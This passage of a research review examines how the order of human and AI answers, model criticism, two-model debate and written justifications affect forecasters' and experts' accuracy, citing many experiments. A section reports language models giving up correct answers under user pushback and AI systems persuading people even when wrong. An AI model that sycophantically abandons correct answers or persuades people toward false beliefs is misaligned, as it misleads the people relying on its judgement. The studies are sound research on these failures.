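Showing the model the doctor's answers made its agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor finds all three of their diagnoses on the model's list. If the model had read only the case, this would be unusual on these two vignettes, and so some reason for confidence. If the model had also read the doctor's answers, it would happen about half the time, and the doctor might mistake copied answers for a second opinion. Copying also makes the model's errors more like the person's, so each can add less to the other.

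The model should therefore answer in a separate session, without seeing the person's answer. This takes almost no extra effort and avoids relying on newer models to copy less than this version of GPT-4 did, though they may.

The copying also changes what the trial's main comparison measures. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first received a blind one, while most of those who saw it second received one that their own answers had influenced. The 3-point difference between the groups combines an effect on the doctors with an effect on the model. The trial did not test the four-stage procedure's arrangement, where the person commits to an answer and then sees an analysis that the model produced without seeing that answer. That arrangement might score higher than 82%, since the doctors would get more ideas they had not already had.

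### How the order affects people

Earlier AI tools could not read their users' answers, so experiments with them show only how order affects the person. The results are mixed. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues asked laypeople to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Berger and colleagues, who reused the data, report that the study recruited 531 people and drew its offender profiles from Pennsylvania sentencing records. Some participants saw a risk-assessment tool's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the tool's. The two groups did not differ clearly in accuracy, false positives or false negatives.

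*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) questions whether equal accuracy means the order made no difference. Its reanalysis found that the best score an ideally rational person could have achieved differed between the groups, so equal accuracy may hide unequal use of the advice. The rearrest study also found that participants' yes-or-no predictions did not follow consistently from the probabilities they stated. A forecaster's probability can change a lot without crossing 50%, so comparing yes-or-no answers could miss most of an order effect on forecasts.

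A year later, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a clear effect among experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings, such as signs of disease, each showed. One group saw an image-recognition system's output alongside the X-ray. The other group had to enter provisional answers before the output appeared.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the system's answer agreed with it less often than those who saw it first, whether it was right or wrong. When the system disagreed with their provisional answer, they rarely changed it and were also less likely to request a colleague's opinion. The second result is worrying because disagreement with a fairly accurate system is a good reason to ask someone else. The system was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answer first followed its mistakes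 as well as its correct answers, so they were only marginally more accurate than those who answered first.

The system's output had minimal influence when findings were critical or life-threatening, which suggests that experts resist anchoring better when the stakes are high. But the study is small. It treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer, and the images were chosen partly because radiologists disagreed about them, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been defensible.

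Time pressure seems to increase the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction on the screen. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the specialist's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

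The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. Specialists who look at an image again after two weeks will give a somewhat different estimate even without the AI. The new estimate and the AI's prediction both depend on the image, so they would be related even if the specialist ignored the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from the AI's influence. The rise under time pressure has a similar weakness, because first estimates made in a hurry were less accurate and so had less to contribute to the final ones.

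The pathology study's results also depend on the choice of measure. The AI's predictions reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, a specialist started on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI and switched to its side. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. A forecaster with a good Brier score could have the same problem if an organisation acts only when a probability passes some limit.

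In the doctors' trial and the radiology study, both groups had the same evidence but saw the AI's answer at different times. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied what people had read before they saw the AI's output. They showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the reviews, in one order or the other, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. Their analysis implies that the summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

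Participants in both orders had already rated the product from its description, so having a first answer could not have caused this difference. Reading the evidence behind the summary reduced its influence. This suggests that analysts are better protected if they read the documents and then make an unaided estimate than if they make a quick guess. However, the study measured opinions about garbage bags and cameras rather than accuracy, and the researchers rewrote the summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

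People also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. Someone who reads the model's answer first probably cannot say afterwards what they would have thought without it.

### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think about a problem before they see advice on it. The tool can ask for a provisional answer first, delay the advice so that people think while they wait, or show it only on request. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier research in which these features reduced people's reliance on AI and improved their performance, but took more of their time. In one of these studies, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed wrong advice less often when they had to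 answer first.

People may follow wrong advice less often because they have become better at recognising it, or because they follow less advice of any kind. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the average switching rates were 34% for correct opposing advice and 20% for wrong opposing advice. Suppose some added friction makes people more reluctant to switch, raising c from 0.63 to 0.9, but no better at telling correct advice from wrong, so that d′ stays at 0.43. The switching rates would then fall to 25% and 13%.

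Friction of this kind helps experts who know more than the model and harms those who know less. If the person is right 90% of the time and the model 60%, accuracy rises from 84.8% to 86.7%. If the person is right 75% of the time and the model 80%, it falls from 78.8% to 78.0%. A study that measured only over-reliance would still report a success, because people follow wrong advice a third less often.

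The radiologists agreed with the system less often when they answered first, whether it was right or wrong. In a study by Green and Chen, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, lay participants gained only slightly from predicting first. Overall, there is stronger evidence that adding friction, such as having people answer first, reduces reliance on the model than that it helps them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

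Warnings have a similar weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice a chatbot's errors. In one study, a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. But when researchers described the kinds of cases in which an AI system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three types of task.

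This makes sense, because a delay gives people no information about whether the advice is right. Writing down their own estimate and reasons first at least gives them something to compare the advice with. An analyst who has noted a base rate and its source can see exactly where the model's figure differs from theirs. None of the experiments described here tested whether writing down reasons improves discrimination, since most participants recorded only an answer or a rating. The doctors wrote down evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may help explain why their revisions were mostly improvements, but that trial had no group that answered first without writing down evidence.

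Making a model's advice too hard to get can also keep people from seeing it, so they miss the good advice as well as the bad. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants had to take an extra step to obtain the AI's advice. Some did not try, and others tried but failed.

People are also less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are confident in their own first answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have a 37% chance at 4 and a 25% chance at 5.

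That would be sensible if confident answers were usually right. In this experiment, people got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, yet their average confidence was 3.66. After seeing the AI's answers, they got 49.8% right. They had read that the system was right about 76% of the time, and always following a system that accurate would have improved their score by about three times as much.

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, groups who saw the AI's answer together with the puzzle scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people who worked without the AI. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, so these groups gained most or all of the possible improvement. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because the puzzles, participants and AI accuracy all differed, but it agrees with the radiology study. When the AI is much better than the person, having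 the person answer first seems to lose a good part of the benefit.

### What answering first buys and costs

For one person, the cost depends mainly on how accurate the model is. In the theory section's example, answering first paid off only if the false alarm rate fell by more than 1.33 percentage points for each point that the hit rate fell. For a person of accuracy h and a model of accuracy m, with independent errors, the general threshold is

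[m/(1 − m)] / [h/(1 − h)]

When the person and the model are equally accurate, this threshold is 1. For a person who is right 75% of the time, it is 0.5 if the model is right 60% of the time and 2.2 if the model is right 87% of the time. The 75% and 87% figures match the scores in the doctors' trial, although those scores are average marks rather than shares of correct answers. A model that accurate is wrong so rarely that a person gains little by resisting it. It is therefore unsurprising that the doctors made better decisions after seeing the model first, but their result is a poor guide to cases where the expert is as good as the model.

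Asking each member of a group for an unaided estimate first can be worthwhile even when it makes each of them slightly less accurate, because it helps keep their errors different.

Having the person answer first adds a modest amount of time. Doctors in the model-second group took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a statistically significant difference. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant. The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first. For a forecast that takes an afternoon, the extra work is mostly writing down a view the analyst would have formed anyway.

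Comparing a person's unaided estimate with their final answer also shows what the model changed. The doctors in the model-first group gave no unaided estimates, so nobody can count how often the model helped or harmed them. An organisation that finds unaided estimates too slow to collect for every question could collect them for a random sample and still learn how its staff use the model.

Another argument for answering first is that it keeps people in practice. Everett and colleagues list the loss of clinical skill among the risks of relying on AI, but their trial lasted only an hour per doctor, too short to test for it. None of the other experiments followed people for long enough either, so the claim is plausible but untested here. Unaided estimates would at least reveal a decline, which revised estimates alone might conceal. If analysts' unaided Brier scores worsen over several years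 on questions of similar difficulty, their employer will know that they have come to depend on the model.

It is unclear how much of this applies to professional forecasting. The clearest evidence of entrenchment comes from radiologists marking findings as present or absent, where changing an answer means admitting a mistake. A forecaster can move from 70% to 62% without admitting a mistake, and the players in Liu and Sinchaisri's game did change their answers substantially. However, radiologists can look at the X-ray again to see who is right, and forecasters have no equivalent check. If forecasters do cling to their first numbers, a coordinator who has their unaided estimates and a blind model answer can combine the two by a fixed rule, without asking anyone to change their mind.

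## Experiments in which a model criticises a person's reasoning

Experiments have found that criticism from a model can lead forecasters to correct mistakes, but can also lead them to abandon sound answers. It is hard to ensure that the criticism corrects more mistakes than it causes when nobody yet knows which answers are sound.

### A model that always disagrees

*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, a preprint, reports the closest test of a model challenging people's forecasts. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) In two experiments, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about how likely various events were. They explained their reasoning for each prediction to a language model, discussed it, and then gave a final prediction. The researchers set the model to respond either supportively or critically. For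 the second experiment, they offered incentives and registered their plans in advance.

Among people whose first prediction was wrong, those who had talked to the critical model ended up closer to the truth than those who had talked to the supportive one, mainly because more of them revised their predictions in the right direction. Talking to a model made first predictions worse if they were already accurate.

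The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it mentions no group that reconsidered without a conversation. The main comparison is therefore between criticism and support, and support may itself do harm. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* carries the University of Michigan's account of an experiment in which 482 American adults each considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and a chatbot then supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made people more confident in their choice, while a challenge did not significantly lower their confidence. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show who judged better. But if support also makes people hold on to wrong predictions, some of the critical model's advantage in the prediction experiments came from the supportive model making people's predictions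 worse.

A forecaster can't seek criticism only for wrong predictions, because they don't know which ones are wrong until the outcome is known. Sorting predictions by outcome also makes disagreement look more useful than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives every event a 70% chance, and a model's criticism always lowers the forecast to 60%. The Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.36 for each event that doesn't happen and worsens from 0.09 to 0.16 for each event that does. Criticism would "help when the forecast was wrong" even if its arguments were worthless, because any reduction from 70% improves the score when the event doesn't happen.

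Whether the forecaster gains overall depends on how often such events happen:

| Share of the 70% forecasts that come true | Average Brier score at 70% | Average Brier score at 60% | Effect of the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 | Better by 0.01 |
| 65% | 0.23 | 0.23 | None |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 | Worse by 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.20 | Worse by 0.03 |

Constant disagreement therefore helps overconfident forecasters and harms well-calibrated ones, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Forecasters can learn from past scores which kind they are, and overconfident ones could then subtract ten points from their forecasts without consulting a model. Criticism improves on this adjustment only if it moves people further when they are wrong than when they are right. The researchers could test this in both experiments by comparing the average movement in the two cases, which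 would be more informative than accuracy among wrong predictions alone.

The researchers recommend adjusting the model's response to how accurate the forecaster's first prediction is likely to be. Before the outcome is known, this can be estimated from the forecaster's record on similar questions. It can also be estimated from the gap between the forecaster's unaided estimate and an answer the model gave without seeing that estimate, as long as the model has a decent record.

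### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group whatever they privately think. Psychologists who compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters mostly favoured the sincere dissenters. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate. One likely reason is that people discount an objection when they know someone was assigned to raise it. However, the study measured the quantity and quality of ideas, which is quite different from measuring the accuracy of a forecast.

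In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate to groups making decisions with a recommendation from a separate AI model. The language model argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on AI more appropriately. This result applies only loosely to a model's criticism of a person's own reasoning, because the language model was criticising another model's advice.

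A model instructed to disagree objects in every case, so the mere fact that it disagrees is no evidence of a mistake. A sincere colleague's objection is evidence of a possible mistake, because the colleague objects only when something seems wrong.

In the theory section's example, the person is right 75% of the time and the model 80%. If the model answers without seeing the person's answer, it is right in 57% of their disagreements. This falls to 25% if the model is told always to argue for the other option, because it is then right only when the person is wrong.

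At the switching rates in that example, the blind answer raises the person's accuracy to 78.8%, while constant disagreement lowers it to 68.5%. To avoid losing accuracy under constant disagreement, people would have to accept correct objections three times as often as wrong ones. In the example, they accept them 1.7 times as often. People who know that the disagreement is automatic might accept fewer objections, which would reduce the loss of accuracy.

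Assigned criticism can still be useful if readers judge the arguments themselves. An attentive analyst learns something when a model's best objection to a 70% forecast is weak. But the instruction to be negative may also make the model's judgement worse. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, compared models told to judge predictions negatively with models told to judge them positively. Both accepted 49% of the predictions, so the negative role did not lead to more rejections, but it did make the model less accurate.

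Dissent can also help without persuading anyone. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* reports five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults and 53,086 estimates. People made one estimate, then a second from the perspective of someone they often disagree with, and the researchers combined the two. This requires no AI model and perhaps a minute of extra work. Experiments in which a model challenges people's reasoning should include a group that uses this method, because otherwise researchers may credit the model with an improvement that people could have made alone.

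### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

An early experiment on forecasting with a chatbot found that even bad assistance seemed to help. On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They analysed 991 participants, each of whom had to exchange at least one message with an assistant.

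One group used GPT-4-Turbo as an assistant, then among the strongest models, with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to give forecasts, so no group worked without a model.

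The table shows the two strong assistants' own forecasts, which the researchers obtained by entering only the question, and the average error of the people in each group. The errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Quantity | Good assistant's forecast | Poor assistant's forecast | Error with weak model | Error with good assistant | Error with poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
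| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
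| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Mean | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Users of the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and users of the poor assistant had 28% less. The difference between these two groups was not significant, although the good assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth than the poor one's on all six questions. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore argue that the benefit came at least partly from something other than the quality of the advice, perhaps from the deliberation that discussing numbers and uncertainty encourages.

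A simpler explanation is that participants needed a rough figure. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and someone whose guess would be wrong by a factor of ten gains a lot even from a forecast that is 46% too high. Both strong assistants offered numbers as well as discussion, while the control group's assistant had instructions not to give a forecast, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A group that saw a number without any discussion would have helped to separate them.

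The results for individual questions suggest that the quality of advice sometimes mattered. The poor assistant's forecast of migrant arrivals was far too high, and its users did hardly better than the control group on that question and worse on the exchange rate. But they did better than the good assistant's users on the share index and flights, even though their assistant's forecasts were less accurate. Participants may have received different numbers in conversation from those the researchers obtained, which would obscure any pattern.

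The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, distorts the averages because it contributed 37% of the control group's total error. Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast with the poor assistant was five orders of magnitude higher, and so closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant.

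Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to exclude the hash rate question, so the exclusion needs some caution, but the confusion is a good reason to make it. They also changed their planned method for limiting extreme errors, because group averages on some questions differed by up to three orders of magnitude. The first version of their preprint gave slightly different figures for the analysis without the hash rate question, 43% and 28%. The abstract of the paper published in 2025 keeps the 41% and 29% and the warning about outliers. Both assistants outperformed the control model with or without the hash rate question, but the claim that good and poor assistants were equally useful depends on including it.

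The effect on groups is more worrying. Schoenegger and colleagues also compared the groups' medians. Without the hash-rate question, the median error score was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. On the same five questions, the poor assistant made individuals more accurate on average but the group's median much less accurate. We would expect this if it replaced scattered errors with a shared bias. The comparison was exploratory and covers only five questions, and when the sixth was included, the group with the poor assistant had the best median of the three.

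This experiment is out of date as a guide to how much a model can help, because it used GPT-4-Turbo without internet access and models have improved a great deal since 2023. It is also an indirect test of a model challenge, because participants could ask for a forecast, criticism or anything else, and did not record a first answer. An improvement after a conversation does not prove that the arguments were good, because people may have picked up a rough number or spent longer on the question.

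### Judging a debate after answering first

When a critic argues only one side, the reader has to work out the other. AI safety researchers have studied an alternative called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The researchers hope debate will let people supervise models that know more than their supervisors. A forecaster has a similar problem when judging the arguments of an articulate critic.

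In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject and rated their confidence. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each copy defended its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words, without access to the participant's first answer.

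In the main debate group, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, participants could question a single copy of the model, which argued for one statement that was true in some sessions and false in others. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started nearly 9 points below the 50% expected from random guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by that much if the debate had only made everyone guess again at random. The published percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-advocate group. With groups of those sizes, the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24 points.

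Results from two other groups in the experiment somewhat strengthen the case for debate. Both groups read debates and then discussed the question, one with other people and the other with two language models that each defended one of the statements. Both started near 50% accuracy. When they are pooled with the main debate group, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% across some 320 people. The discussions added little, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2% after people talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% after they talked to the models.

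People who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. In the two samples where people read a debate alone or before talking to others, final answers were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An analyst who is still unsure after reading both sides should therefore say so, for example by giving a wider range.

Other experiments gave mixed results on how much two-sided argument helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI advisors on opposing sides did 4% to 10% better than those who heard one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.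 Presumably the arguments also made some people doubt the model when it was right, the same trade-off as in the experiments with the disagreeing model.

Some of these differences may depend on whether the arguments draw on information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which debate outperformed a single advocate when the debaters had access to a text that the judge could not see. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly. This suggests that arguments are most useful when they supply facts the reader does not have, which for a forecaster might be a missed deadline or a better set of past cases.

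Debates about facts are also easier to judge than debates about forecasts in one respect. In these experiments, one statement was true and the other false, so judges only had to choose between them. When the debate is about a forecast, both sides are usually partly right, and the analyst has to decide how much each point should change the probability.

### Models that give way and models that persuade

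Models sometimes withdraw correct answers when a user pushes back, so if a model drops an objection after an analyst answers it, the objection was not necessarily weak. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, most of them at the first objection. Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, using three false claims and three kinds of pressure, and one of the three models gave way.

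Models differ a lot in this respect. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, researchers asked "Are you sure?" after each answer. o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, changed 12 of its 40 answers, mostly for the worse, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The other models tested, including its successor o1, changed none. But a short question with no argument is only mild pressure. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, and found that Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a single advocate. After full debates, accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 and fell, though not significantly, for Claude Sonnet 4.

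When a model withdraws an objection, the analyst should be less reassured if the model also tends to withdraw correct objections. Suppose half of an analyst's replies to criticism are sound, and the model withdraws its objection after 90% of the sound replies and 60% of the unsound ones. A withdrawal then raises the chance that the reply was sound only from 50% to 60%. If the model withdrew after just 20% of unsound replies, the chance would rise to 82%. Most analysts don't know these rates for the model they use, so they should not count its agreement as support.

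The opposite failure is a model that persuades someone when it is wrong. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither comparison measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate. A model criticising a forecast is usually not instructed to win the argument, but a request for "the strongest possible case against my estimate" comes close to that instruction. In the experiments with a disagreeing model, people whose first predictions were accurate became less accurate after the conversation.

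Experts can notice some flaws in a model's criticism, such as a wrong date or an irrelevant comparison. Flaws are harder to notice when the model cites facts the experts don't know, which is also when criticism could help most. The experts then have to look the facts up.

A model told to be accommodating gives useless criticism, but telling it to resist pressure instead does not make its criticism sound. Analysts can avoid both problems more easily by changing what they ask for and ending the exchange after one round.

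### A form of challenge that follows from the evidence

The evidence favours a challenge in which the model first answers without seeing the person's answer, then gives the strongest case on both sides, with checkable evidence for each point and no pressure to agree.

The coordinator should obtain the model's blind answer before showing it any analyst's estimate, since a model that has read a person's answer tends to repeat it. Without a blind answer, nobody can tell whether the model criticises an estimate because it has a different view of the case or only because it was told to criticise. The coordinator can withhold the blind answer from the analyst, which limits the shared error described in the theory section, and still use it later, for example to choose which estimates most need a second look.

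In the same session, the model can then write the strongest case for a probability above the base rate and the strongest case for one below it. The base rate is a good reference point because it doesn't reveal any analyst's view. The final part of the challenge checks the analyst's own reasons for errors and omissions. It is the only part that requires the analyst's unaided estimate, and it belongs in a separate session.

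For the drug approval in the first section, the case for a higher probability might be that the regulator has approved most similar applications on time, and the case for a lower one that it has missed several recent deadlines. Analyst E, who started at 70%, and Analyst A, who started at 30%, would both see these two cases. Each would find support for their estimate as well as objections to it, so the model would not be pushing each analyst away from their starting estimate.

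Two-sided criticism can also mislead, because giving both sides equal space can make a weak case look as good as a strong one and pull sound forecasts towards 50%. If events that an analyst puts at 95% happen 95% of the time, moving those forecasts to 85% worsens the average Brier score by 0.01. The request should therefore allow the model to write little or nothing for one side if there is little to say for it.

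Every factual claim should come with a source, a date and the supporting passage. Links alone are not enough, because someone has to open the document. An analyst with little time could check only the claims that would change the estimate by more than a few percentage points, and disregard any of those without a usable source.

There should be no pressure to agree on either side. The request should say that the model may find nothing wrong. It should not mention the analyst's seniority or tell the model to change the analyst's mind. The analyst does not need to win the model's agreement, and can settle each objection in the reason record without reopening the chat. If a reply seems necessary, the analyst can give both arguments to a new session without saying who wrote which.

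A suitable request might read: "Give the strongest evidence that the probability is above the base rate and the strongest evidence that it is below. For each point, name a source I can check and quote the relevant passage. If one side has little support, say so. Do not recommend a final figure."

The table shows how far experiments have tested each feature.

| Feature | Closest evidence | Still untested |
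|---|---|---|
| Blind model answer first | In the doctors' trial, the model's list covered all of a doctor's diagnoses far more often when it had read them | Whether a blind answer makes revised forecasts more accurate |
| Strongest case on both sides | Debate did better than a single advocate in two experiments, while two-sided arguments gave no overall gain in another | Whether it helps with probabilities of future events |
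| Checkable evidence for each point | Debate was more useful when debaters had a text that the judge lacked | Whether forecasters check the sources, and whether checking improves their estimates |
| No pressure to agree | Models withdrew correct answers under pressure, and people with accurate predictions became less accurate after talking to a model | Whether one neutral round does better than a longer exchange |

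None of these experiments tested the four features together. An organisation could do so by randomly assigning questions either to a challenge with all four features or to an equal period of reconsidering alone. Detecting an average improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score would take roughly 1,300 independent forecasts in each group, assuming the change in score from each revision varies about as much as it does for a move from 70% to 60%.

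## Records and experiments on written reasons for accepting or overriding a model

Recording reasons could improve judgement in three ways. Writing a reason may make analysts think harder before they accept or reject one of the model's points. Knowing that a colleague will read it makes them accountable for the choice. Once the outcome is known, the record also provides data on whether they chose well. Each benefit can occur without the others. For example, writing a reason may help an analyst think even if nobody reads it, and a carelessly written reason may still provide useful data.

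Most of the evidence is older than language models and comes from sales forecasting, where software extrapolates from past demand and staff can override its forecast. Overriding a forecast is much like rejecting a model's advice, except that staff see the forecast without first making their own estimate.

### Does writing a reason make people choose better?

Software that extrapolates past sales cannot allow for a special event such as a promotion, so staff should change its forecast when such an event is coming and otherwise leave it alone. Earlier research had found that people did not do this reliably, changing forecasts that were already good and ignoring forecasts that would have been a good starting point. Goodwin (2000) tested three remedies in an experiment published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In the first, the statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly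 asked to change it. In the second, the person had to record a reason for any change. In the third, the person entered the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast.

The first two remedies improved accuracy and the third was less successful. Requiring a reason significantly reduced needless changes without reducing useful ones, according to a later summary by Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. They add that merely asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" also reduced needless changes, so some of the benefit of a written reason may come from the extra step rather than the reasoning.

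Only people who wanted to override the software's forecast had to take that extra step of explaining their choice. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, recommends written justification partly because it makes overriding harder. This is sensible when the software is usually right. But asking for reasons only when people reject a language model's criticism would push them towards accepting bad points as well as good ones. In the four-stage procedure, people give a reason whether they accept or reject a point.

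The 2011 experiment shows how much forecasts could improve with better selection. Goodwin and colleagues had 130 business students forecast a product's demand for 41 months, with a statistical forecast on the screen. Nine months had a sales promotion, and seven had only rumours, such as a sales manager's feeling that trade would pick up. The table shows the average percentage errors of the 44 students who worked without restrictions or guidance, measured against underlying demand before the researchers added random noise.

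| Type of month | Number of months | Forecasts that students changed | Changes that improved accuracy | Error of the software alone | Error after students' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 21% | 21% | 19.6% | 22.9% |
| Rumour | 7 | 51% | 30% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Promotion | 9 | 76% | 83% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| All | 41 | 38% | 50% | 22.4% | 23.4% |

The students could tell a promotion from an ordinary month, and their changes in promotion months helped a lot. But promotions were rare, so the harm from needless changes outweighed the benefit. If the students had made changes only in promotion months, the overall error would have been about 20.8%, lower than the software's error or their own.

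Goodwin and colleagues tested two ways of getting closer to that figure, and neither worked. When the system banned small changes, many students made larger ones instead. They also changed fewer forecasts in promotion months (65% instead of 76%), and their overall error rose to 27.1%. Another group saw a message advising them when to change the forecast and when to leave it. They ignored advice to leave it 77% of the time, so having to press a button to confirm the change was usually not enough to make them reconsider. Writing a reason takes more effort and did better in Goodwin's earlier experiment, but nobody compared the two methods directly.

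The closest test with a language model is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), which took place in a university course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions, four of them sound and four deliberately flawed. The flaws included an invented theory with fictitious references and a data source irrelevant to the proposal. The main comparison covered 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion either with or without a written justification.

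| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Written justification | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas from the theory section. Students who wrote justifications rejected more flawed suggestions and accepted at least as many sound ones, so their discrimination improved greatly. This is much better than the usual result of adding friction, where people accept less advice of every kind.

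Students who justified their choices still accepted about 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions each, and many of their justifications were superficial. The result may not extend to subtler errors, since an invented reference is easier to detect than a plausible but irrelevant base rate. Tao and colleagues tested the requirement as a whole, so they can't tell whether the writing, the extra time or the prospect of a reader produced the effect.

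No published experiment seems to have tested whether written reasons for accepting or rejecting a language model's points make forecasts more accurate. Of the two closest experiments, Goodwin's gave forecasters no arguments to assess, and the writing experiment included arguments but did not involve forecasting.

### Answering to other people

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation of having to explain oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

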